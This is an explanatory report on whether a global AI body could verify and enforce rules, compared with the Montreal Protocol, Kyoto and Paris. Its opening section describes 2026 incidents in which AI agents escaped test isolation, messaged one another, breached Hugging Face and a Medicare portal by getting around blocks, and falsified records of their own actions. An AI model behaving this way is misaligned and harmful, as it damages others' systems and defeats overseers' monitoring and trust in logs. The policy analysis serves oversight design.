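# Whether a global AI body could verify and enforce rules, and what earlier treaties show

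## What an international body for AI would have to do

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI), created by agreement between states, would check how companies and governments build the most capable AI systems and act when a company or government breaks the agreed rules. At the start of December 2026, no organisation had that authority. Scholars and officials had discussed the idea for several years, mostly as a precaution against systems that did not yet exist. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made it more pressing. In both, AI systems at an American company entered computers belonging to others without being told to by any person.

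### The incidents of 2026

The company was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July it was testing how well several of its models could attack software, which helps a developer decide what safeguards a product needs. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a virtual computer with no internet access.

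*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of 898 exercises, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 kept looking for other ways to pass. They left messages for one another in a tool OpenAI used to install software, and they used the same tool to reach the internet. On 11 and 12 July they broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

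Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until four days later, when its staff connected the break-in to an alarm its monitoring had raised on 19 July. The company said so publicly on 21 July. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

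OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and the investigators differed somewhat on the motive. OpenAI put most weight on agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, a less noticed finding that may matter more to anyone designing an inspection. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The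 falsifications were all small, but an inspector who relies on a developer's logs would have to ask whether the system under inspection had altered them.

The Australian case came earlier and did less damage. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it at a *Press conference* (2026) in New York on 24 September. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI model was working on a question about public spending on medicines when a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it. The model found a way around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. By 24 September, investigators had found no sign that it had reached anyone's personal information.

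The delay angered the government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reconstructed the sequence from documents that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, the company emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

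Neither incident caused great harm, and part of the lesson is simply that OpenAI had neglected basic computer security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, drew the same lesson. More worryingly, the Panel also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one country can spread to others. Diplomats were already paying more attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), noted that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General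 Assembly's September debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

### Five tasks that proposals often merge

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the Panel's findings by noting a call for an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states", dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The call is typical of proposals for an AI body, which tend to combine five tasks that require different powers: assessing evidence, setting standards, verifying, enforcing and sharing benefits.

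Assessing evidence is the easiest task for states to accept, since it commits them to nothing. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence already does this. Its preliminary report (2026) described its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments what went wrong at OpenAI but not what to require of the company.

Setting standards means writing down what counts as good enough. The Panel's brief on the July incident, which Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, listed failures in network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and response. A standard would turn such a list into requirements, such as how strictly a developer must isolate an agent during a test, or how many hours it has to warn the owner of a computer that an agent has entered.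 A body can set standards without inspecting anyone. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, writes safety standards for air travel, and national authorities apply them.

Verifying is much harder. The METR and Redwood visit to OpenAI helps show how far checking by invitation can go. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read raw records that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI decided which dates they could study and could redact non-public information from their report, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. Unlike inspectors with a legal right of entry, such investigators depend on companies inviting them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage future invitations, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

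The volume of material is a separate obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Information Age reported that OpenAI's wider search for similar incidents covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year of searching at one company would cost over $180 million. An international inspectorate could hardly repeat such a search, so it would have to sample the data or look for something simpler to check.

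Enforcement requires leverage over whoever broke the rule. After the Medicare breach, Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence under Australian law, and his government can set conditions for companies that want to operate in Australia. Those are national powers, however. No treaty obliged the United States to make its AI companies report such incidents to other governments, so there was no international reporting obligation to enforce.

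Sharing the benefits of AI could spread them more evenly and give states a reason to join a treaty. The United Nations quoted its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that the gains from AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. A state with no advanced AI industry has little reason to join a treaty that only restrains others, but it has more reason if membership brings access to models, computing or training.

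Four further terms recur in discussions of treaties, and people often use them loosely. The 1946 international whaling convention provides an example of each.

- **Verification** is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party (a state that has formally bound itself to a treaty) does what it promised. In the 1970s whaling countries began to exchange observers, who could compare actual catches with the reported ones.
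- **Compliance** is conduct that matches a party's obligations, whatever the reason. Landlocked Switzerland complies with the ban on commercial whaling without effort, which says little about the strength of the treaty.
- **Enforcement** is imposing a cost on a party that breaks its obligations, or withholding a benefit from it. A United States law of 1971 lets the president ban fish imports from countries whose fleets undermine conservation agreements, including the whaling limits.
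- **Legitimacy** is acceptance by states and publics that a body has the right to decide, because of who is represented, how it decides and what it achieves. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 after arguing for years that the majority had turned a body for managing whaling into one for ending it.

### How a treaty binds a state

A state joins a treaty by first signing it and then ratifying it. Signing shows that the state intends to join, and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratifying, usually after a vote in the state's parliament, makes the treaty's obligations legally binding on it. Many treaties have been signed but never ratified by an important country. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996, the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. A treaty places no obligations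 on states that stay out, and its members can normally leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Treaties of this kind also bind states rather than companies. An AI treaty would apply to OpenAI only if the United States ratified it and then implemented it through American law. The consent of the few countries with leading AI companies therefore matters more than the number of countries that sign.

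No world police force exists to enforce treaties. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. Two of those members, the United States and China, are the leading AI powers. In practice, the other parties to a treaty impose its penalties by restricting trade, withdrawing aid or suspending privileges, and they do so only if they think it is worth the harm to themselves.

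The free-rider problem explains why states may break or avoid even a treaty that would benefit all of them. Suppose ten states consider a safety rule. Each state that follows it loses 3 units but makes all ten states, itself included, better off by 1. If everyone follows the rule, each state ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. A state that stays out while the other nine follow it gets 9. Whatever the others do, a state does better by 2 if it stays out, and if all ten reason this way, they all end up with 0. A treaty can change this by attaching a penalty worth more than 2 to staying out, or by reserving a benefit worth more than 2 for those who join. A penalty only works, however, if someone can tell who broke the rule. With AI, the temptation may be larger than in this example, because a state that ignores a limit also gains an advantage over its rivals.

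### What the rules would apply to

Most proposals concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because this group changes, a treaty would need a way to define which models it covers. A common proposal is to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output, and it can take 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers train models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With 50,000 such chips, the work would take about 23 days at full speed, and longer in practice.

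That arithmetic interests treaty designers because tens of thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Compute thresholds, the amounts of computing above which a rule applies, rest on this reasoning. But in the 2026 incidents, counting OpenAI's chips would not have revealed that agents were writing to each other. Checking products at release would not have been enough either, because the model behind most of the July attack and the model that entered the Medicare portal were both internal and not intended for the public.

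### The question and the four precedents

Whether a global AI body is feasible therefore depends on which rules it would apply, whom they would bind, who would check compliance, and what would follow from a violation. A duty to report serious incidents within days would be a small burden on developers, but a developer that keeps quiet may escape notice, as OpenAI could have in the Medicare case. A cap on training compute would give inspectors something physical to look for, but the states leading in AI would have far more to lose by agreeing to it.

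Four existing arrangements deal with those questions in different ways. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer with binding limits and trade measures. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state set its own climate target. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into industrial plants, whose owners, like AI companies, have trade secrets to protect. The UN Global Compact asks companies for voluntary promises, and many commitments on AI so far have also been voluntary.

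| Arrangement | Rules | Who is bound | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Limits on ozone-depleting substances | States | Treaty bodies, from national data | Help first, then possible loss of treaty privileges, including trade |
| Paris Agreement | Self-set climate targets and a duty to report | States | Expert reviewers, from national reports | No penalty |
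| OPCW | Ban on chemical weapons | States | International inspectors on site | Loss of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |
| UN Global Compact | Ten broad principles | No one in law; companies volunteer | Companies report on themselves | Removal from the list for failing to report |

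## How the Montreal Protocol secured compliance

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, could rise into this layer and destroy it. British scientists reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

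The Montreal Protocol has done unusually well. Every UN member state has joined. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls this rare. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, put the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. Yet the treaty gives international inspectors no right to enter chemical plants. Its parties relied on limits, trade rules, money and reporting, and anyone hoping to copy the treaty for AI needs to know which of these mattered.

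### Limits that the parties could tighten

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), each party must keep its yearly production and consumption of each group of substances below a cap. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. A government can therefore work out the figure from factory and customs records, without measuring how much gas people use. The protocol also weights each substance by how much ozone it destroys compared with the gas CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. The cap applies to the group's weighted total, so a country can choose which gas in the group to cut first.

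The original schedule would only have halved CFC use in developed countries by the end of the 1990s, but later meetings made it stricter. Developed countries had to hold their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it to 25% of that level by 1994 and reach zero by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers.

The parties could move this quickly because the treaty lets them tighten limits on substances already on its list without ratification by national parliaments, a procedure known as an adjustment. If they cannot agree by consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing-country parties and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds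 had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the largest users. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with the two majorities. In practice the parties have agreed their adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Developed countries must cut them to 15% of their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to 20% by 2045. In July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, 25 parties had not ratified the amendment.

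The parties also have to review their limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its costs. Many members of the technology panel come from industries that use the chemicals, so they have an interest in the outcome but also know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator. The same panel estimates how much money developing countries will need. Its estimate for the next three years was a main topic of the preparatory talks in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

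### Trade with countries outside the treaty

People most often propose copying the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties. Under the current wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of non-parties' products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs and halons. A country that stayed out would lose foreign suppliers of CFCs and foreign customers for appliances containing them.

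The first version, the Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 4*, was weaker because its 1993 export ban applied only to developing-country parties. Developed countries could still sell to non-parties, but an accounting rule discouraged this. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its own consumption, so selling 50 tonnes to a non-party used up 50 tonnes of the seller's domestic allowance.

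Parties may trade normally with a state outside the protocol if they find that it complies fully with the limits and has supplied the data to prove it, so the trade restrictions depend more on what a state does than on whether it has signed. A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment. The 25 states outside the Kigali Amendment will therefore face bans on trade in HFCs from 2033 unless they join or qualify for the exemption.

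The parties considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used.

### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and expected their use of refrigeration to grow. The Montreal Protocol therefore gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the chemicals it first controlled ten extra years to comply. In the meantime, they could increase their consumption up to that limit. For a country of a billion people, the limit was 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world CFC use in 1986. The grace period made it easier for developing countries to join, but if China and India had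 used their full allowance, they could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

China and India at first stayed out of the Protocol and asked for money. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from developed countries to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the Fund can pay for that equipment, but not for a larger factory. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

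Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the Fund's Executive Committee. Decisions put to a vote need two-thirds of the members present and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or award money without the other group's support. The Committee pays many grants in instalments and can hold back the next one if a country misses its target, which gives it a modest means of enforcement. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 to provide the Fund with $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

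The bargain also protects developing countries that cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive. Such a country can notify the Secretariat, and nobody can then start the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties have met to consider its case.

### Reporting and the non-compliance procedure

Each party sends the Secretariat its production, import and export figures within nine months of the end of each year. It reports separately what it destroyed and what it used as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals), because neither counts towards its limit. Since 2000, parties have also had to license imports and exports. This lets the Secretariat check trading partners' figures against each other. If one country reports exporting 100 tonnes to a neighbour that reports importing 40, one of them has to explain the difference.

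The treaty left the parties to decide later how to respond to violations, and they adopted a full procedure in 1992. A case can begin when a party reports its own difficulties, another party raises a concern, or the Secretariat finds a possible violation in the data. It goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which asks for an explanation and usually negotiates a plan with yearly targets. The full meeting of the parties then decides the case and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, including funding and the right to trade in controlled substances. Suspension can leave a party in much the same position as a country outside the treaty.

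Most cases never get that far. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties adopted all nine decisions the Committee had proposed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). A government that admits a problem is likely to receive a plan, and often money, so it has some reason to report honestly. The weakness is that the Committee mostly sees what governments choose to declare.

### When joining pays

A simplified game with ten identical states makes it easier to see what trade restrictions add. When a state cuts its emissions, all ten states gain 2 each, but that state also loses 5. A state that cuts alone therefore ends up 3 worse off. If all ten cut, each ends up with 20 − 5 = 15, but a state that free-rides while the other nine cut gets 18.

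Now suppose that every party stops trading with outsiders, and that each party's ban reduces an outsider's net benefit by 1. Let *k* be the number of other states that have already joined. A state's net benefit is 2(*k* + 1) − 5 if it joins and 2*k* − *k* if it stays out. The difference is *k* − 3, so a state gains by joining only if more than three others have already joined.

| Others already in | Payoff if the state joins | Payoff if it stays out | Gain from joining |
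|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either no state joins, because none wants to go first, or all ten join and none wants to leave. A minimum-participation clause helps states move from the first outcome to the second by delaying all obligations until enough of them have ratified. With a minimum of five in this game, a state can ratify early without the risk of bearing the costs alone. Once the treaty takes effect, each of the five has four partners and does better by staying, and the other five do better by joining.

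The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The consumption threshold mattered more, because eleven small countries could have imposed only a very weak ban on trade with non-parties. The parties met both conditions in time for the treaty to enter into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

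The game leaves out the cost of a trade ban to the countries that impose it, whose exporters also lose customers. If that cost is high, outsiders may doubt that the parties will carry out the threat. The threat was credible for CFCs because production could have moved to countries outside the treaty without a ban, which gave the parties their own reasons to restrict the trade.

### Did the treaty change incentives, or were the cuts worthwhile anyway?

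The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that the Protocol succeeded because it changed what states stood to gain from joining. Trade restrictions made staying out costly, the minimum-participation clause made joining early safe, and the Fund paid countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. The game above simplifies his reasoning.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on national self-interest. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compared what the Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would have cost the United States. In the late 1980s, American officials had estimated that the CFC cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, were about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. On those figures,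 the United States had no incentive to free-ride. Substitutes were also feasible, and the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, began supporting international limits in 1986.

The order of events supports Sunstein's account of how the treaty began. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, long before any trade penalty existed. His argument explains less well why nearly every other country followed. A country with few CFC factories and a mostly dark-skinned population, at lower risk of skin cancer, had less to gain from its own cuts. In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), Duncan Brack pointed to South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production but changed course when it saw that it could lose export markets. The dates on which China and India joined suggest that money mattered too.

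CFC substitutes were close enough to ready to make a treaty thinkable, but the treaty is also part of why companies finished developing them. DuPont had scaled back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded. In 1986 it said they could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

The two explanations are compatible. Suppose four of the ten states in the game are like those Sunstein describes, and gain enough from their own cuts to make them whatever the others do. Once those four form a treaty and restrict trade, a fifth state gains by joining, and so does each one after it, as Barrett's argument predicts. On this reading, trade restrictions can spread a treaty only after a few large countries have wanted the rules for their own benefit. The evidence is limited because parties hardly ever had to use the restrictions against a holdout.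 Almost every country joined, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

### Russia and its neighbours in the 1990s

The first serious test of the non-compliance procedure came from countries that wanted to comply but were short of money. Russia had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and, as an industrial country, qualified for neither the grace period nor the Multilateral Fund. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they might miss the 1996 deadline and asked for more time.

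The Implementation Committee treated the announcement as an admission. In December 1995 the parties asked Russia for a detailed phase-out plan and supported international funding for it. Over Russia's objection, they also allowed it to export the chemicals only to a few other former Soviet states. The lawyer Jacob Werksman, who described the case in a 1996 article, saw it as a test of whether a cooperative procedure could also apply pressure. In practice, Russia's access to the money depended on its cooperation with the Committee.

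The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, paid to convert Russian factories. Ten donor governments paid, through the World Bank, to close the country's remaining CFC plants, which stopped production in December 2000. That was about five years late, and in the meantime smugglers had sold CFCs from the former Soviet Union in Western countries. It was still a good result for a government in economic collapse, and a fine would hardly have helped that government build new factories. But the procedure had a great advantage in this case because Russia had reported itself.

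### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The more revealing case began with measurements of the air. By 2010, every party was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, apart from small exemptions, and reported production was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

Scientists can estimate total emissions without any reports from governments. The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2% of it a year, or about 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 60,000. The estimate depends on how well scientists know the rate of destruction and the movement of air between regions, but they can still detect a large change in emissions.

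Stephen Montzka and colleagues did this calculation with measurements from remote stations around the world and published the result in *Nature* in 2018. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen steadily until 2012, then declined about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Leaks from old products were an unlikely cause, since leakage would have had to jump suddenly. The gas was also building up in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and readings in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Montzka's team concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

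To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from two stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When wind reaches a station from a polluting area, the concentration of the gas there rises for hours or days. The researchers ran weather models backwards to work out which areas the air had crossed and how much gas each would have had to release to produce the measured rise. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China explained roughly half of the global rise, but the rest remained unexplained, partly because too few stations covered other regions.

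In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, found supporting evidence on the ground. It contacted foam companies in ten Chinese provinces, and 18 of 21 confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China had been one of the Multilateral Fund's largest recipients, and in 1999 the Fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC production.

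China's government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam producers, closed illegal plants and tightened its monitoring. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using the same two island stations, found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. If the drop lasted, the damage to the ozone layer would be small, although foam made while emissions were high still contained between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of additional gas.

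The parties never formally found China in violation. Publicity, pressure from other governments and China's own enforcement were enough to restore compliance. That outcome is encouraging, but the first publication came more than five years after the rise in emissions began, and the emitters happened to be upwind and within range of two monitoring stations.

### The ozone layer today, and a shrinking ability to watch it

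In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to a summary by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The full text of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the American government's agency for the oceans and atmosphere, is due at the end of 2026.

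The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusual weather. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if concentrations of ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 levels. The exemption for feedstock is a more lasting concern. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) covered research indicating that emissions from feedstock chemicals, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade. A group of parties discussed feedstock in 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

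The atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than governments' reports can explain, a gap similar to the one in the CFC-11 case. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that factories create as an unwanted by-product, and since 2020 parties to the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy it as far as practicable. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties responded to the gap by encouraging one another to share measurements voluntarily and asking their scientists for more analysis. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that lack them, especially in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reported a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing. Governments are slow to pay for monitoring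 that could reveal their own violations, even under the most successful environmental treaty.

### What carries over to AI

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so the Protocol had few producers to deal with. Similarly, a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, and they depend on chips from even fewer manufacturers. A treaty could reach them through two or three governments. But in the game any four states could start the treaty, whereas either the United States or China could block an AI treaty by staying out.

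The adjustment procedure would suit AI well, because a compute threshold written into a treaty could be out of date before every state had ratified it, and a vote could change it within months. The two-majority rule could be adapted to require the consent of most states with frontier developers and most states without them. The United States and China accepted that they could be outvoted on refrigerants, but it is unclear whether they would accept this on AI.

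The comparison between AI and the Montreal Protocol is weakest on measurement. CFC-11 escapes into the shared atmosphere, so scientists at a station on a Japanese island can detect emissions from China without China's permission. A training run leaves no such trace abroad, and even a full count of the chips would not show what they were computing. In the 2026 incidents, the closest equivalent to the island station was a victim such as Hugging Face, but victims can miss an intrusion, as Australia did.

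Trade restrictions have a similar limit. States can ban the sale of chips to outsiders, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Banning products made with a forbidden model would be closer to the restriction that the parties gave up on in 1993, because software, like a circuit board, may not contain any trace of what was used to make it.

States could give up CFCs without losing what they used them for, since a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold. A cap on training compute would limit the very capability that companies want to sell and armies want to have. American officials in the 1980s were also persuaded by an estimate of skin cancer cases, and no one has a comparable estimate for AI. Rules on isolating test agents or reporting incidents are closer to the CFC case, because a developer could follow them and still sell the same product.

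## What the Paris Agreement's pledges and reports achieve

Governments have tried two kinds of treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets and a penalty for missing them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own target and has no penalty. Both operate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that set a general goal of avoiding dangerous warming. People who call for "an AI Paris Agreement" want to copy a treaty that was designed largely in reaction to Kyoto.

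### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Kyoto capped each industrialised country's total emissions for 2008–2012. Canada, for example, had to average 6% below its 1990 level. A country that expected to exceed its cap could buy spare allowances from one that expected to stay below. Developing countries, including China, had no caps.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions cap had 100 days after the final review of its data to buy enough allowances to cover the excess, according to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. If it failed, the enforcement branch of a Compliance Committee would declare it in breach, bar it from selling allowances, and reduce its allowance for the next period by the excess plus 30%, so a country that was 100 million tonnes over would lose 130 million tonnes. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said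 at the time that this gave the treaty "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006).

However, the deduction came out of a future allowance that governments had yet to negotiate, so a country facing it could insist on a looser target or refuse to take one at all. The deduction's legal force was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any binding penalty and the parties never adopted one.

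The United States, then the largest emitter, never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Its Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) blamed negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify.

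Canada did ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but by 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the first commitment period ended. Maclean's *Canada out of Kyoto* reported that environment minister Peter Kent said leaving would save $14 billion in penalties. Kyoto had no fines, so the figure makes sense only as the cost of buying allowances abroad. Kent also complained that the treaty did not limit American or Chinese emissions, according to IISD (2011). The UNFCCC secretariat's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) left open whether Canada still had to report in full on the years when it had been a party.

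Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol had met their targets, nine of them only by buying allowances. Russia and Ukraine had met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. World emissions still rose, mostly in countries without caps. Kyoto's penalty applied only to countries that chose to remain in the treaty, and a country could leave one year after giving written notice.

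### How Paris works

The negotiators in Paris stopped trying to agree on a target for each country and instead tried to include every country. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets a goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying for 1.5°C. Every five years, each party files a nationally determined contribution, a climate plan with a target the party chooses. One country may promise to cut its total emissions by half and another to emit less per unit of economic output. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

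Under the transparency framework in Article 13, each party reports an inventory of its emissions, which it mostly calculates rather than measures. If its power stations burn a million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 2.4 million tonnes. It also supplies the data needed to track progress towards its pledge. Outside experts then review the report, point out gaps and suggest improvements, and other governments can ask questions. The treaty requires all this to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", so there are no unannounced inspections of power stations, and the reviewers may not judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough.

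Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The stocktake can show that the world's pledges add up to too little, but it does not specify how much more any country should do. Governments are supposed to take the result into account in their next pledges.

Article 15 creates a committee to promote compliance, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case when a party fails to file a pledge or a required report. It can then ask for an explanation, recommend a plan and publish a finding that the party failed to meet its obligation. It cannot open a case against a party that files on time but misses its target, even by a wide margin.

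| | Legally binding | Left to each party |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | File a new one every five years | How ambitious it is, and whether the party meets it |
| National policy | Pursue measures aimed at the pledge | Which measures, and how strict |
| Reporting | Supply an emissions inventory and progress data | Whether to act on reviewers' advice |

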